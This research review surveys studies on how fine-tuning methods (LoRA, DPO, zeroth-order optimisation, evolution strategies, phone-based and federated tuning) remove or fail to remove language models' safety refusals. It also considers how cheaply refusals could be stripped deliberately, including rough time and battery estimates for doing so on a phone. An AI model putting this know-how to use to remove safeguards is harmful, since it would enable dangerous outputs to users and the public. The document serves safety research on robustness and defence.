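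### Training the refusals back in

A company could give a model from a public repository more safety training before using it, in case someone has removed its refusals. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, using each of the six methods and two public safety datasets.

In most cases, DPO was the best method for restoring refusals on Llama 3.1, even though it had been one of the weakest at removing them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many kinds of acceptable answer in safety datasets. A method that imitates these answers may copy their wording, while DPO learns what makes one answer safer than another. But DPO was not the best method on the models tuned with LoRA or QLoRA, and it tended to reduce Llama's general ability.

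The choice of safety data also mattered. Fine-tuning with LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA had removed refusals from versions of Llama 3.1, leaving 68% to 76% of their answers unsafe. Retraining these models on the less effective safety dataset with LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or IA3 lowered that share by at most 20 percentage points, so about half or more of their answers were still unsafe.

Retraining could also make models less safe or less capable. Most of the Gemma 2 models had never lost their refusals, and more safety training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. The same sometimes happened to versions of Llama 3.1 tuned with IA3 or DPO. In one case, retraining with LoRA reduced a Llama model's average score on the general tests from 77.5 to 55.8. A company therefore takes a risk if it retrains a model as a precaution without knowing whether anyone has tampered with it.

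Zhang and colleagues also removed and restored Llama 3.1's refusals five times in a row with ORPO. With the less effective safety data, the first retraining lowered the share of unsafe responses only from 74% to 63%, and in later rounds it settled at about 77% regardless of further training. The better dataset worked well at first, but retraining and harmful training both had slightly less effect each round, and the model's general ability slowly declined.

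### LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning with the best settings

A comparison at default settings can favour one method by accident. To avoid this in TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues trained the model 40 times with different settings for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack. They kept the most harmful run that stayed within their limit on lost accuracy.

They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own scoring method. A judge model checks whether an answer complies, then rates how specific and convincing it is, which gives a score from 0 to 1. A vague or confused answer scores low even if the model didn't refuse, so the score is a better measure of useful help with harmful requests than an attack success rate is.

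Averaged over 21 models, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data scored 0.82 and LoRA scored 0.81. The most effective of the nine attacks, which presented the harmful data differently, also trained only LoRA matrices and scored 0.84. The best of 40 runs will partly reflect luck, but this applies equally to both methods. For someone who can try many settings, LoRA is almost as effective as ordinary fine-tuning and needs less memory.

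Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers from each of several models before and after LoRA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused three of the ten requests before LoRA and replied directly to all ten after it. The post-trained version of Qwen3-4B went from five refusals to two. Ten answers are too few for a precise rate, and a direct reply can still be harmless, but these answers make it less likely that the scores were high because the judge scored nonsense as helpful.

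LoRA was at least as effective on the two larger models as on their smaller versions. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller version. The larger models were tested in fewer trials.

Very small models can look more resistant than they are. Across all the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 on average and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, but they refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were less specific and less convincing.

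The 21 models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, so the search does not show whether Gemma 2 would keep its refusals under LoRA if someone looked for better settings.

### Harmless data

Most people who use LoRA don't want to remove refusals, so the results on harmless data matter more to them. Taraghi and colleagues tuned four models on two widely used collections of ordinary conversations, using LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and the related P-tuning. They made 264 tuned models and analysed 235, excluding ten that failed to run properly and 19 that had become much worse at conversation.

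Their safety score is the percentage of answers to Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions that Llama Guard 2 rated safe. Before tuning, the score was 93.9 for Llama 3, 92.1 for Gemma, 83.9 for Qwen2.5 and 55.2 for Mistral. After tuning, it fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant.

This average combines methods with quite different effects. LoRA and IA3 tended to make models slightly safer, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to make them less safe. IA3's effect varied least, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and P-tuning's varied most, at 10.9 points. P-tuning also lowered safety in all 11 categories of harmful request.

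Taraghi and colleagues suggest that LoRA and IA3 leave more of the safety training intact because they modify only a small set of weights, while prompt-based methods alter the model's input. The number of weights modified is a doubtful explanation, since prompt tuning changes none of them. The change to the input is a more plausible one, because refusals depend on how a model interprets a request, and prompt-based methods place trained vectors before every request.

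The base model mattered about as much as the method. Mistral was the least stable, with large gains under LoRA and IA3 in some runs and the largest losses under P-tuning. It also had the most room to improve, at almost 45 points compared with no more than 6 for Llama 3. Gemma was the only model with a significant average decline.

Programming data had a clearer effect than conversations. Taraghi and colleagues trained 96 more models on coding exercises, and overall safety fell significantly compared with the original models. But they found no significant difference in safety between these models and matching ones tuned on conversations. LoRA and IA3 again reduced safety less than the prompt-based methods.

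Other researchers have found that LoRA does weaken refusals when the training data is harmless. In *SaLoRA* (2025), LoRA and two of its variants reduced safety in every model tested. Hossain and colleagues also saw harmfulness rise, but they kept the most harmful of 40 runs, so their result shows how harmful a model can become after such training. The averages from Taraghi and colleagues are closer to what usually happens.

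### Why some studies find LoRA worse than ordinary fine-tuning

Taraghi and colleagues didn't include ordinary fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether LoRA is the safer choice for a developer with harmless data. Two studies that compared the two methods found LoRA less safe. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time with LoRA and 63.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Two other attacks in the same comparison succeeded 64.0% and 10.0% of the time with LoRA, and 23.7% and 3.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. These gaps are much larger than the 0.01 difference between the two methods in TamperBench, which was in the opposite direction.

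The second study, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), found a likely cause in the training data. It examined LLaVA, a model that can discuss images. LLaVA's developers built it by fine-tuning Vicuna, a text-only language model, on questions and answers about images. The LoRA versions answered more harmful requests than the versions made by ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

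When Zong and colleagues ran a safety classifier over this supposedly harmless data, it flagged some unsafe examples. They removed those examples and retrained the models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse, in AdvBench and in the unsafe part of XSTest, another public set of test questions.

| Model size and test | Vicuna | Ordinary, original data | LoRA, original data | Ordinary, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
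|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 7B, XSTest | 9.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 13B, AdvBench | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 13B, XSTest | 5.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

With the original data, LoRA was less safe than ordinary fine-tuning in all four comparisons. With the cleaned data, the difference almost disappeared in two of them, slightly favoured LoRA in a third, and remained only for the larger model on XSTest. That remaining gap is eight answers out of 200 unsafe questions and could easily be chance. Zong and colleagues conclude that LoRA picks up a small number of harmful examples more readily than ordinary fine-tuning does. Cleaning the data didn't restore Vicuna's original safety with either method, so harmless image data also did some damage.

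Changing the training data can even reverse LoRA's effect on a single model. In tests by Li and colleagues, LoRA on harmless data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. After they mixed in a small share of harmful examples, attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on the Llama and Qwen models they tested. Some of the disagreement about LoRA and harmless data may therefore come from datasets that are less harmless than their users believe. But *SaLoRA* reports damage from data free of harmful content, so this can't be the whole explanation.

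The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could also produce a false difference between LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning, because the two tend to work best at different rates. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which is about adding safety rather than removing it, reports that a high rate makes the model lose existing knowledge under ordinary fine-tuning, while a low rate makes LoRA learn slowly. Researchers who use one rate for both methods may mostly be measuring which method that rate suits.

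*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives an idea of how much the learning rate matters on a related task, sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. A first comparison of LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning was inconclusive. The researchers then chose a learning rate for each method separately and repeated the test with 15 random seeds per method. LoRA scored 84.45% and ordinary fine-tuning 84.07%, which they counted as equivalent. The new rates had raised LoRA's score by 1.88 points and lowered ordinary fine-tuning's by 0.56. Refusing prompts is a different task from sorting them and may be more sensitive to the learning rate, but an effect of about 2 points is far smaller than the 21-point and 40-point gaps in the attacks on Llama 3.1.

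Taraghi and colleagues found that the learning rate had little effect on safety, but they excluded models that failed to run, which came mainly from tuning at the higher rate or from particular combinations of method and dataset. Their finding therefore applies to models that still worked after tuning. Among those models, a developer can't count on a lower rate to protect refusals.

How much damage LoRA does compared with ordinary fine-tuning can depend on the base model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful data and found that Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers 73.6% of the time with LoRA and 73.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma 2, the rates were 8.9% and 51.3%. The base model can't explain all of the conflict, however, because the benign-data attacks that favoured LoRA so strongly were also on Llama 3.1.

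A model's family also doesn't reliably predict how well its safety training survives fine-tuning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 resisted harmful data better than any other model. But in tests by Taraghi and colleagues, the older Gemma was the only model that became significantly less safe after training on harmless conversations. The two studies used different methods and data, so it's unclear whether Google made the newer model more robust or the Gemma models resist one kind of training better than another.

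Of the three explanations, data has the best support, because Zong and colleagues changed only the data and the gap mostly closed. The learning rate probably accounts for some of the smaller differences. Neither has been shown to explain the large gaps on Llama 3.1. This uncertainty matters most to developers who want to keep a model's refusals and may train it only once or twice. It matters less to someone who wants to remove them, because that person can choose the data, try many settings and switch models if the first one keeps its refusals.

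## Can gradient-free fine-tuning remove refusals too?

Gradient-free fine-tuning can probably remove refusals, but the preprint literature up to autumn 2026 appears to contain no direct test. Such a test would tune the weights of a safety-trained model on harmful examples with zeroth-order optimisation or evolution strategies, and count refusals before and after. Many preprints report experiments of this kind with LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning. Gradient-free tests may exist that were never published or were described only on a forum.

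*WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result. It used an evolution strategy to choose a small set of coefficients for a direct edit to the weights, which raised one model's share of unsafe answers from 2% to over 80%. The search covered only edits that target refusals, so the result doesn't show whether a random search over billions of weights would find such a change.

### Ten zeroth-order steps on safety data

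In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu and colleagues measured refusals after zeroth-order optimisation, but they were trying to strengthen the refusals. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of gradient-based safety training and then ten zeroth-order steps on the same safety data. The table shows attack success rates before and after those ten steps, first without and then with the disturbances from their noise tests.

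| Disturbance | HarmBench classifier, before | After | No refusal phrase, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Weights at 4 bits | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Weights and activations at 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 26.4% | 24.9% |

Without a disturbance, the ten steps made no measurable difference. The clearest gain is with 4-bit weights. If the test had 300 requests, which would fit the rates, the classifier flagged seven fewer harmful answers, which could easily be chance. Counting phrases gave 16 fewer, which is less likely to be chance.

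The row for weight noise is odd because the theory behind the method predicts resistance to weight noise. The likely reason is that ten steps hardly moved the weights; perplexity only went from 9.4069 to 9.4067. A change that small can't do much against noise, but it can push some weights across a rounding boundary, which changes the errors introduced by 4-bit storage. Part of the gain with 4-bit weights may therefore come from luckier rounding errors rather than sturdier refusals.

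Liu and colleagues also concentrated the ten steps on the four layers where disturbances did the most harm. This changed the model more and lowered the HarmBench rate under weight noise from 12.0% to 10.7%. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, the rate fell from 14.7% to 12.3%. But the same ten steps on layers 28 to 31 raised the rate with 4-bit weights from 9.0% to 13.7%, even though the training data consisted of safety examples. In a separate comparison, 100 gradient steps followed by ten zeroth-order steps gave a lower average attack success rate under disturbance than 110 gradient steps. The benefit may be real, but it is small and depends on details such as which layers are trained.

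The zeroth-order stage used 32% as much peak memory as the gradient stage, but each step took longer, about 15 seconds compared with 11.5.

Liu and colleagues consider zeroth-order optimisation too slow and unstable to replace gradient-based safety training, which would also count against using it to remove refusals. They base this on a convergence bound rather than a run that used only zeroth-order steps. Such a bound gives a step size guaranteed to work under certain assumptions, but larger steps may work too. MeZO's results on ordinary tasks are much better than classical bounds would suggest.

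### Preference training without backpropagation

Developers often do safety training with preference methods such as DPO, so it matters whether a gradient-free method can teach preferences. A method that can teach a model to prefer refusing harmful requests could presumably also teach it to prefer complying with them.

Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe their work in *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* as the first to apply zeroth-order methods to preference optimisation. On summarisation, translation and conversation, their method consistently raised the reward and took about as long as gradient methods, but it did not perform as well as some of the best gradient methods.

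A later experiment shows how badly plain MeZO can do. In *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, Huang and Galatolo (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared MeZO with ordinary DPO and with their own guided method, which measures how the model's activations differ between the preferred and rejected answers and perturbs most of the weights only along a few directions that reflect this difference. A larger Qwen model then compared answers to 500 new prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

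| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO against the starting model | 25.8% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Guided method against the starting model | 34.6% | 36.8% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary DPO against the starting model | 26.6% | 55.0% | 18.4% |
| Guided method against ordinary DPO | 34.2% | 32.8% | 33.0% |

MeZO made the model worse. The MeZO-tuned model won 129 comparisons with the starting model and lost 187, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The guided method's lead over the starting model, 173 wins to 143 losses, is less certain. Both gradient-free methods produced fewer ties than ordinary DPO, which suggests they changed more of the model's answers, improving some and worsening others.

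During training, MeZO's loss sometimes fell below that of the guided method. This falling loss on the training examples didn't translate into better answers, which weakens any argument that behaviour will change as intended because the loss goes down. However, whether to refuse is a much coarser distinction than which of two replies is slightly better. The judge also gave a combined verdict on helpfulness and harmlessness, which doesn't show what happened to refusals.

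Cruder signals can also work. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only one bit of information from each random perturbation: whether it made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. They perturbed only the output layer of models that had already had preference training, and they report improvements on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The corrections were small, but they show that very noisy measurements can still provide a usable preference signal.

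### What unlearning suggests

Unlearning is training that makes a model forget particular knowledge and keep the rest. It resembles the removal of refusals, since both try to erase one thing the model has learned without harming anything else. The usual objective adds two losses:

L_forget + λ · L_retain

The first falls as the model forgets the chosen material, the second falls as it keeps its other knowledge, and λ sets the balance between them.

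In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of optimiser affects how long the forgetting lasts. They made 7-billion-parameter models forget text they had learned, either the Harry Potter books or a collection of BBC news articles, then measured how much of it the models could still recite or answer questions about. At first, models trained with zeroth-order optimisation remembered more of the text they should have forgotten, and lost more of the knowledge they should have kept, than models trained with Adam.

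Lang and colleagues then tried to restore the unlearned text, either by rounding the weights to 4 bits or by fine-tuning the model on some of that text for 100 steps. The model that had unlearned the Harry Potter text with zeroth-order optimisation now retained the least of it. The pattern was similar for facts about invented authors and for hazardous biological knowledge, where they fine-tuned on 40 of the unlearned examples.

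A generally damaged model might also relearn slowly, so some of this apparent durability could be a side effect of lost ability. Lang and colleagues report that cruder optimisers didn't necessarily reduce general ability on broader tests, so damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect. They also achieved both good forgetting and good durability by alternating between Adam and zeroth-order steps and finishing with zeroth-order steps.

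If these results carry over to refusals, zeroth-order optimisation alone would remove refusals less cleanly than gradient-based training and do more harm to other abilities. The removal might then be harder to reverse with later safety training. However, the analogy is weak in one respect, because removing refusals is probably easier than unlearning. Unlearning has to suppress knowledge stored in the weights, while a model that stops refusing mostly goes back to using knowledge it never lost.

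Lang and colleagues suspected that zeroth-order training ends in a different region of weight space than training with Adam, so they mixed the weights of two models, one trained each way. Performance didn't stay steady across the mixtures, whereas Hoy and colleagues found no such break between models trained with evolution strategies and GRPO. The two studies had different objectives, models and gradient-free methods. The two models in Lang and colleagues' unlearning study also performed differently to begin with, so performance had to change somewhere between them. It is too early to say that gradient-free training generally ends in a different region.

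### Removing refusals on purpose

In principle, someone could use gradient-free fine-tuning to remove refusals deliberately. For small perturbations, the zeroth-order estimate equals the gradient on average, whatever the training examples contain. The method therefore applies to refusals just as it does to film-review classification. If the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, the average step makes compliance more likely.

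The average leaves out the noise around it, and whether that noise matters depends on how hard the task is. MeZO came close to ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment tasks but fell well behind on word meaning. Removing refusals looks more like the sentiment tasks, because a pre-trained model can already write the answers and safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites work reporting that refusals in newer models involve several directions and separate components for different kinds of harm, which may make these models harder targets. Even so, the number of directions would be tiny compared with the number of weights.

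Zeroth-order fine-tuning makes slow progress, but it may still be fast enough to remove refusals. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat reached a harmfulness rate of 50.0% after only five gradient updates. If a zeroth-order run needs 30 times as many, its 150 updates would take less than 40 minutes at the speed that Liu and colleagues recorded. This estimate is very rough because the ratio comes from ordinary tasks and depends on the curvature of the loss, which could be less favourable for harmful examples. Still, the ratio would have to be far worse for time alone to make the method impractical.

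Evolution strategies face a different difficulty because they learn only from differences between the scores of perturbed copies of the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.3% of requests, as Llama-2-7b-Chat did at first, and each copy is given 200 requests. The copies would average 0.6 harmful answers, and most would score zero or one, largely by luck, so the program would have almost no information to learn from. If the model already gave harmful answers to 10% of requests, the copies would average 20, and the differences between their scores would carry more information.

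GRPO has the same weakness because it also compares scored answers with one another, but *Fool's Gold* cites work in which GRPO removed a model's refusals and preserved its usefulness. Evolution strategies have roughly matched GRPO on puzzles, mathematics and reading, which is probably the best indirect evidence that they could also match it at removing refusals. However, GRPO gets more information from each answer by calculating how each weight affects the answer's probability.

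The most serious objection is that noise could ruin the model before it stops refusing, roughly as random weight noise did in the tests by Liu and colleagues. MeZO's poor results in preference training and the loss of knowledge in the unlearning study also support this objection.

But a gradient-free run also makes useful changes to the weights, alongside the random drift. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, 100 iterations of evolution strategies on the Countdown puzzle raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, while its general knowledge score barely changed. The useful changes took effect long before the drift did much harm. There is no obvious reason why a run couldn't also remove refusals before the drift does much harm. How much harm the drift does by then would depend on how many updates the removal takes, because the drift continues with every update.

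The remaining argument against removal is that zeroth-order optimisation tends towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights matter little. The tendency follows from what the method minimises. Because it measures the loss only at perturbed weights, it follows the gradient of a smoothed loss:

average of L(θ + εz) ≈ L(θ) + ½ε² · tr H

The last term is a penalty on curvature. In the earlier example with two weights and L = a² + 4b², the total curvature tr H is 10. With ε = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0005, compared with a loss of 5 at the starting point. The penalty therefore pushes the weights only weakly towards flatter regions unless the total curvature is very large, as it may be in a model with billions of weights.

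The L in this formula is the loss on whatever data the person chose. With safety data, the method moves the model toward a flat region where it refuses, and flatness seems to help there. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes gradient-based safety training that also aims for flatter regions, and the Mistral and Qwen models that reached them kept more of their safety through later fine-tuning on Alpaca. With harmful data, the method would move the model toward a flat region where it complies. Flatness could then make the removal of refusals more durable, which agrees with the unlearning results, and it gives no reason to think that the refusals would survive.

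These objections make it likely that gradient-free removal would take more computation than LoRA and leave a somewhat worse model, but they give little reason to expect it to fail. If a careful search over settings left refusals intact while the same data removed them through LoRA, that would imply that refusals depend on directions that are unusually hard to measure with random perturbations.

### Losing refusals by accident

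A person who tunes a model on harmless data isn't searching for the settings that do the most damage, but possibly nobody is checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Results from gradient-based fine-tuning suggest how large the problem could be. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when two models were trained on several tasks in a row, every sequence without a protective measure ended with a higher HarmBench attack success rate than the original model's. The rate depended heavily on task order. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 5.8%. After training on question answering, its rate was 10.4% if that task came first and averaged 47.7% if it came last.

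MeZO would also cause part of this damage, because in its usual form it trains on the same fixed answers as ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that, for mathematics and code, the step that improves the task also makes refusals slightly less likely. Where this happens, the average zeroth-order step has the same effect. A MeZO run that learns less of the task would probably also remove fewer refusals in this way.

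Some objectives can also weaken refusals in a less obvious way. DPO rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, even if the preferred answer doesn't become more likely. Suppose a model gives each of the two a probability of 30%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The loss falls because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but the probability of all other answers has risen from 40% to 78%.

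If both answers were refusals, one better worded than the other, some of that 78% may be compliance. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which DPO training on such answers made a small Gemma model answer instead of refusing. Zeroth-order DPO minimises the same loss, so it can have the same effect even without backpropagation. Chen and colleagues' one-bit test is less prone to this problem because it counts a perturbation as good only if the preferred answer itself becomes more likely.

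Evolution strategies score answers that the model wrote itself, which may help preserve refusals. Fraser and colleagues found that a model lost far fewer refusals when trained on its own answers than when trained on human-written ones. However, Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies eroded everyday reasoning long after performance on the new task had stopped improving, and refusals could erode in the same way.

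Hoy and colleagues also measured how far training on one task shifted the model's answers on others, using KL divergence, which is zero if the model gives every continuation the same probability as before. After training on mathematics, the shift on chemistry questions was 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. Over the whole sequence of tasks, the average shift on the other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task with evolution strategies, and 23% with GRPO. The 53% figure varied widely across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Refusing harmful requests is also a behaviour outside the training task, so these results give more reason to suspect evolution strategies of disturbing it.

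But disturbing the weights doesn't necessarily make a model more compliant. On tests unrelated to the training, moving the weights along the direction found by evolution strategies harmed performance about as much as moving them the same distance in a random direction. The noise experiments are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the drift, and in those experiments refusals mostly outlasted general ability. The comparison is rough because the unit of the weight noise is unclear.

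A short, harmless run with evolution strategies would therefore most likely cause a modest loss of refusals or none. A long run is riskier, and the loss of refusals would probably come with a visible decline in other abilities. Abdi and colleagues have published their tuned models, so someone could check this prediction by running a standard refusal test on them and on the originals, without training anything.

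## What changes when the fine-tuning runs on the user's own device?

Early in 2025, *MobiLLM* (2025) still described phones as incapable of fine-tuning language models. It reported that training a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 16 examples at a time required more than 70 GB of memory, while a typical phone had 4 to 12 GB. By October 2026, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, had tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone from start to finish. Training changes the weights in the same way on a phone as on a server, but moving it to a phone changes who can see the training data, test the tuned model and withdraw it.

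### What a phone can tune

Geyko and colleagues used an iPhone 17 Pro with 12 GB of memory, of which iOS let their app use about 6 GB. They stored an open-weight model, SmolLM3-3B, at 4 bits per weight and trained LoRA matrices on top, as QLoRA does. They processed one example at a time and recomputed most activations instead of storing them. With examples of 1,024 tokens, peak memory was 4.1 GB. Without the recomputation, iOS shut the app down at 512 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model fit in memory only with examples of up to 256 tokens, which was too short for nearly all of their data.

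The data were product reviews by individual users, and the model learned to predict how each user would rate a product. Each run made three passes over one user's reviews.

| Reviews | Tokens processed | Time, plugged in | Battery used, unplugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 0.64 million | 1.9 hours | 47% |
| 550 | 1.11 million | 3.5 hours | 80% |
| 987 | 2.35 million | 7.2 hours | ran out after 55% of the steps |

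The phone heated up within minutes, and its speed fell to about half. Every schedule with pauses for cooling completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training. Over a whole run, each token took about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, because iOS cuts off an app's access to the graphics processor when the app moves to the background. An app could hardly run hours of training like this without the phone's owner noticing.

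Removing refusals may take much less training. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat reached a harmfulness rate of 50% after five updates on ten examples. If each update used all ten examples, and each example had about 530 tokens, as is typical in the review data, the phone would process 26,500 tokens. At the rates above, that would take about five minutes and 2% of the battery. This is only a rough guide to the amount of work, because Qi and colleagues changed every weight of a larger model.

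Geyko and colleagues tested whether training on a phone gives the same result as training on a server. They trained adapters for 100 users on a film-tagging task, which took a median of three minutes per user. The phone-trained adapters tagged 48.6% of films correctly and the server-trained ones 48.8%, and the two gave the same answer 92% of the time. The study didn't measure refusals, but given this close match, results from servers should also apply to phones, including the finding by Zhang and colleagues that QLoRA raised Llama 3.1's share of unsafe answers by 33 points.

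Cheaper and older phones are much more limited. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) trains models with up to about 1 billion parameters on Android phones. On two Huawei phones with 8 GB of memory, several models ran out of memory until the researchers turned on a series of memory-saving measures. In one test, a single training step took about five minutes, and the battery fell below 60% after 53 steps.

The smallest boards have far less memory than phones. Lin and colleagues tuned a small convolutional network, a type of model used mostly for images, on devices with as little as 256 KB of memory. A language model with half a billion parameters takes about 250 MB at 4 bits per weight, roughly a thousand times as much. A larger board with 8 GB has enough memory for the models that phones can tune, but its processor may be much slower.

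Laptops have more memory than phones. On the iPhone, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model used 4.7 GB with examples of 32 tokens and 5.6 GB with examples of 256. If memory use kept growing at that rate, examples of 1,024 tokens would need about 8.5 GB, which should fit on a laptop with 16 GB.

### Backpropagation fits on a phone too

Gradient-free fine-tuning needs little more memory than running the model, so it once seemed the natural choice for phones. In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) tested this at Apple on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with 8 GB of memory. They compared backpropagation with MeZO, a gradient-free method, by using each to train LoRA matrices on 256-token examples.

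| Model | Backpropagation, time per step | Memory | MeZO, time per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 s | 320 MB | 2.7 s | 319 MB |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.1 s | 460 MB | 5.5 s | 452 MB |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18.0 s | 662 MB | 10.3 s | 554 MB |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.5 s | 569 MB | 4.9 s | 564 MB |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.6 s | 1,029 MB | 16.9 s | 962 MB |

Backpropagation needed at most 20% more memory than MeZO, and for three of the five models the difference was 2% or less. Song and Tang achieved this by keeping the compressed weights in the phone's storage, loading them one layer at a time, and moving the saved activations to storage until the backward pass needed them. Memory use then peaked at the end of the network, where the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which MeZO also has to do.

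The quality of the software affected memory use more than the choice of method did. PocketLLM, an earlier system that also used MeZO on a phone, needed 6.5 GB of memory for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Song and Tang needed about a tenth of that for models of similar size, with or without backpropagation.

MeZO's steps were faster, but it needed far more of them. In a simulation on a server, backpropagation substantially improved the models' predictions of Wikipedia text within 100 steps. MeZO had improved them only slightly after 1,000 steps, and even 100,000 steps improved them less than 1,000 steps of backpropagation did. At the measured speeds, 1,000 steps of backpropagation with the 3-billion-parameter model would take five hours on the phone, and 100,000 steps of MeZO would take almost twelve days, before any slowdown from heat.

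Predicting Wikipedia text is probably a harder test for MeZO than removing refusals, which seems to require a simpler change in behaviour. Even so, someone with a recent phone has little reason to give up backpropagation. Gradient-free methods still have an advantage when the software can run a model but can't train it. In August 2026, Geyko and colleagues examined eleven programs for running or training models and found that six had no backward pass for quantised weights.

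### Adapters for built-in models

Apple and Microsoft have let developers train LoRA adapters for the models built into their operating systems, but neither company's training ran on the user's phone. Apple required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics card. With Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica*, a developer trains the adapter on a data-centre card in Microsoft's cloud, usually in 45 to 60 minutes, then downloads it and loads it on a Windows PC.

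The safety instructions for developers are brief. Apple told developers to evaluate their adapters for AI safety but left them to design the evaluation. They needed Apple's permission to release an adapter in an app, but not to train one or test it on their own devices. Microsoft warns that a model can pick up harmful content from its training data, lose general abilities or repeat private data. It doesn't warn that harmless data can also weaken refusals, the risk developers are least likely to think of.

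Both companies also use filters that are separate from the model. Microsoft's filter covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. It applies to prompts and answers by default, but developers can adjust how strict it is. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple staff member explains that the model may refuse a request even when a developer has turned Apple's filter off. A LoRA adapter can weaken those refusals but doesn't alter the filter, so an app's users still have some protection after a careless fine-tune if the developer leaves the filter on. The filter does little to stop a developer who wants harmful answers. Some harmful requests, such as many kinds of fraud, also don't clearly belong to any of Microsoft's four categories.

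Apple has since dropped adapters, so developers can no longer tune its latest model. They can tune an open-weight model and put that in the app instead, and Apple has made it easier to use other models. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, since June 2026 developers have been able to use any language model through the same programming framework, including models that run on the device. Apple also advertises access to thousands of models from Hugging Face.

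### Many devices, one model

In federated tuning, many devices train copies of the same model on their own data and send only the changes to a server. The server averages the changes and sends the new model back for another round. If device k has nₖ examples and produces the change Δₖ, the new weights are

θ_new = θ + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_KΔ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

where K is the number of devices. If every device takes a single plain gradient step of the same size, this average equals one step on all the data combined. A few participants with harmful examples then have the same effect as a few harmful examples in an ordinary dataset. Li and colleagues found that even a small share of such examples could remove most refusals. When devices take many steps between rounds, the match is only approximate.

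Averaging limits each participant's influence. With 1,000 devices holding equal amounts of data, each contributes a thousandth of the change. A dishonest participant can send a larger change than its data would produce, so the server needs to limit the size of the changes it accepts. Averaging offers less protection against accidental damage. Changes that differ from device to device partly cancel out, but if harmless training makes every copy slightly more compliant, that shared change remains in the average.

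With LoRA, averaging can also produce a model that none of the devices has tested. Suppose each thin matrix is a single number. One device has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = −1 and A = −1. BA = 1 on both devices, so they made the same change to the model. If the server averages B and A separately, it gets 0 for each, and the change disappears. Real matrices rarely cancel this completely, but the combined model still needs its own refusal test.

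The server can run that test after every round and return to an earlier version if refusals have dropped. It can't easily screen the training data, because the arrangement is meant to keep that data private. The privacy is incomplete, however. Geyko and colleagues cite work in which researchers reconstructed private inputs from the gradients or activations that devices had sent.

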